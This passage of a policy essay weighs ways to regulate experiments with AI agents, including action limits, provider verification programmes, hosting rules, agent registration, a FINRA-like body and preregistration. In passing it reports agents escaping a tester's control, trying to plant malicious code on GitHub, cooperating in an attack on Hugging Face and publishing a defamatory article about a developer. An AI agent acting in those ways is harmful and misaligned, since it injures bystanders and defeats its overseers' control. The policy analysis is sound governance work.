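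A regulator could grade agent experiments in a similar way. An experiment on an ordinary model with its filters on would need only registration. An experiment on a model that can find unknown software flaws would need approval if the model's filters were off and it had any route to the internet, even one the tester believed was closed. The grade should depend on the danger of the experiment, because checks on an applicant's legitimacy can easily turn into tests of status. Carter and Butchello warn that such checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. One of their interviewees wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to assess applications.

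*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes grading agents by how many actions they may take without human intervention. A developer or deployer would file the actions an agent may take, the longest sequence it may take before someone steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is good evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions is very low-risk. Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction, but the idea also works for smaller dangers, since a regulator could count only actions that affect the outside world.

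Raising the limit one action at a time would be far too slow. If each step required a week of evidence, raising the charity agents' limit from 50 emails to 500 would take more than eight years. Doubling the limit each time would take only four steps, but each step would involve more guesswork.

Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but admits having no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance. Agents started cooperating in roughly this way before the Hugging Face attack, and a limit on each agent would have had little effect. A limit on the whole experiment would be safer, provided the operator could count all of its agents' actions.

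### Model providers as gatekeepers

The companies that rent out powerful models already decide who may use them with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the top two are open only to organizations:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorized attacks to test security | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids |
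| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organization must attest to background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic, and show evidence of competence. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Access therefore depends on both the applicant's status and the evidence it provides. Independent researchers can't go beyond the first tier, however skilled they are, but universities and nonprofits that meet the other requirements can.

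OpenAI's programme is somewhat more open to individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI aims to use objective criteria to serve legitimate users "of all sizes". According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), ordinary verified users still can't have the model attack third-party systems. In May the company offered people who defend critical infrastructure a limited preview of a more permissive model.

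Providers are well placed to enforce a rule because they can withdraw access within minutes, wherever the customer is. A law could require them to see a registration or approval number before they turn the filters off. The law could also limit providers' discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees violations of its policies, and a rejected applicant's main recourse is to apply again after seven days. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model. By then, Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. A public rule that required written reasons for decisions and allowed an independent appeal would be fairer to applicants with less influence and to researchers who have criticized the provider.

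Provider checks would still miss most of the five applicants. The programmes screen for hacking, so the nonprofit and the student could run their agents on ordinary accounts without applying. The frontier developer would be checking itself. AISI passed the checks as a trusted partner and still lost control of its agents. OpenAI says wider access depends on knowing who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized, but an ID check establishes only who the user is.

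Customers can also divide their work between providers. The operator of the matplotlib agent rotated between models from several companies, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Each company presumably saw only part of what the agent did.

### Hosting firms

Many operators rent the computers their agents run on. A hosting firm knows who pays the bill and can shut a machine down, even if the model on it came from somewhere else. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes using this power to control foreign models in the United States. Hosts could not offer a closed foreign model until a regulatory body had certified the version that Americans would use. For models with downloadable files, a regulator would keep a register of those that had passed publicly funded tests. Companies could deploy only registered models,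 and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards.

Thomas accepts that a determined person could still reach a banned model, and expects the rules to cover businesses better than individuals. Hosts also know little about what their customers are doing. A rented server that sends 300 emails for a charity's agents looks much like one that sends a newsletter. Requiring hosts to read their customers' traffic would invade the privacy of millions of people to find a few experiments. A more reasonable rule would require hosts to verify customers who rent enough computing power to run many capable agents, and to respond quickly when a victim reports an attack.

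Chandra and colleagues describe a stronger control, a signed licence that a chip checks before it does any work. The licence would set a computing budget and an expiry date, and the agent would stop when either ran out. The hardware is still at the prototype stage. Even if new chips had it, the hobbyist could use an old chip. A computing budget is also a crude limit on harm, because sending one malicious email takes very little computing.

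### Agent registration and identification

Victims and websites could help enforce a rule if they knew whose agent they were dealing with. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares agents to companies, which must register a name and an address where people can serve legal papers. If the law held users or developers liable for their agents, each agent would need to be publicly linked to an accountable person or business. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own assets and be sued themselves, in which case they would also need money or insurance to pay claims.

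The most useful part of Hadfield's proposal is that it could require anyone who does business with an agent to check its registration, much as banks check that a company exists before they open an account for it. Revoking the registration would then work as an "off-switch", because nobody could lawfully trade with the agent. Private registers can manage dealings between their own members, but Hadfield argues that third parties need a public one. Those third parties include most bystanders, who never chose to deal with the agent.

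The off-switch depends on counterparties checking. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a message apparently written by an AI agent. According to the message, an online task market accepted the agent without an identity check, and Google and Proton Mail accepted its emails, while a stricter small company refused one. This is weak evidence, since the agent was describing its own experience, but it shows how easily an unregistered agent might find a counterparty that doesn't check.

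Revocation also does little against an agent that isn't trading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to accept their registration, and an agent on a forum can claim to be a person. The forum could catch it only by making members prove they are human, which many would reasonably dislike. Registration is therefore most useful for honest experiments, where it gives recipients a way to complain and the regulator someone to call.

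### Websites' own terms

Website owners can set their own conditions without waiting for a law. The matplotlib project, for example, required a person who understood the changes to vouch for any new code, according to Shambaugh's account in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The policy kept an AI agent's code out, but it could not stop the agent from then publishing an article about Shambaugh. The agent's operator later said he had not read the article before it was published.

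Terms of service also work badly when nobody notices a violation. AISI's agent tried to plant malicious code on GitHub. After AISI reported the activity, GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms, and the two organizations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. A large platform can at least investigate and suspend accounts, but the volunteers who ran the German wiki had far fewer resources.

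A law could require experimenters to obey these terms and make a violation grounds for stopping an experiment. This would protect forums like r/changemyview. It would also let a shop forbid the price study described earlier, so the law should exempt approved research of that kind.

### Downloadable models and experiments sold as products

Every enforcement point is weaker when an operator has a copy of the model. Carter and Butchello point out that developers can't recall a fully released model, and that users can remove its built-in safeguards. If the operator also owns the computer, there is no provider or hosting firm to refuse service. The remaining controls are restrictions on the operator's internet connection, the defences of the websites the agent visits, and a police investigation after something goes wrong.

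A rule on experiments can't make up for this. The best time to act is before a developer releases a dangerous model's files, while testing can still change the decision to release them. After release, registration should be easy enough for careful people to use, and potential victims need better security whether or not the law restricts experiments. Barring whole categories of people from experimenting would mostly affect those who obey the law.

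The law should apply to any agent that can affect outsiders, whether its operator is doing research or selling a product. This would make it harder for operators to avoid the rules by relabelling experiments as products, or products as research. Osogami's limits and Hadfield's register would both work this way, since neither depends on whether the agent is part of an experiment.

Anthropic's programme is stricter about products. Approved organizations can use the less restricted models for their own security work, but need separate approval for each service or product they offer to customers. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Under rules like these, calling an experiment a product would make permission harder to get.

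A rule that covers products as well as experiments would apply to a huge number of harmless agents, such as those that book flights, so its basic conditions have to be very light. A company with thousands of shopping agents might register once for all of them, and an individual who uses a commercial assistant could rely on the seller's registration.

### A self-regulatory body

In 2026 several American officials and companies proposed a regulatory body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. According to Thomas, Google and the head of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea, and the Treasury secretary helped develop a version that the White House was reviewing in July.

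Thomas would make membership in the body compulsory for anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models exceed. A federal supervisor, rather than the body, would update the threshold. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three. A levy on computing providers would pay for the staff, because good AI engineers earn about $1 million a year and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. The staff would audit developers' practices and test their models, including those meant only for internal use. This would cover some of the testing that went wrong in 2026.

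The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that such a body could decide which companies stay in business. Courts allow private organizations to help regulate only if public officials keep the final say, so the more power the body has, the more supervision it needs. That supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation is meant to avoid. Cato cites securities regulation, where Congress greatly expanded the federal agency's control in 1975. It would prefer several specialized private bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and another for biology, each supervised by an existing agency. Government would keep the power to impose penalties or exclude a company. Cato concedes that developers might then look for the most lenient body.

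Thomas answers that an independent board, a federal veto and appeals to the courts can limit both capture and overreach. This is plausible when an industry body sets rules for developers' own tests. The body would be much less suitable for deciding who else may experiment, because universities, nonprofits and hobbyists would have no vote in it, while the companies they study would be its members. It could write containment standards and inspect its members' test facilities, while a public agency ran the open register and decided on approvals. That division would also meet Cato's demand that exclusion remain a government decision.

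### Preregistration

Researchers in many fields publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, so that they can't quietly change them to get a better result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that agent research needs this practice too. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse, so a researcher could have reached almost any conclusion by choosing among them.

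Vaccaro's preregistration template requires the exact model version, the full prompts, the planned analysis and a history of earlier trials. Critics say preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since researchers can run it first and register it later. Vaccaro answers that cheap repetition makes it more tempting to rerun an experiment until it gives the desired result and hide the earlier attempts. Researchers can still lie about earlier trials, but Vaccaro argues that requiring them to disclose those trials makes cheating riskier.

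The template is meant to make results credible, not to limit agents' contact with strangers, so an agent in a perfectly preregistered study could still send abusive emails. But each new attempt in a live experiment affects more bystanders, so a plan that fixed the number of attempts in advance would protect some of them. A reviewer could use the same plan to check the message limit and the stopping rule. If publishing it would warn a shop that it was being studied, the registry could keep the plan sealed until the experiment ended.
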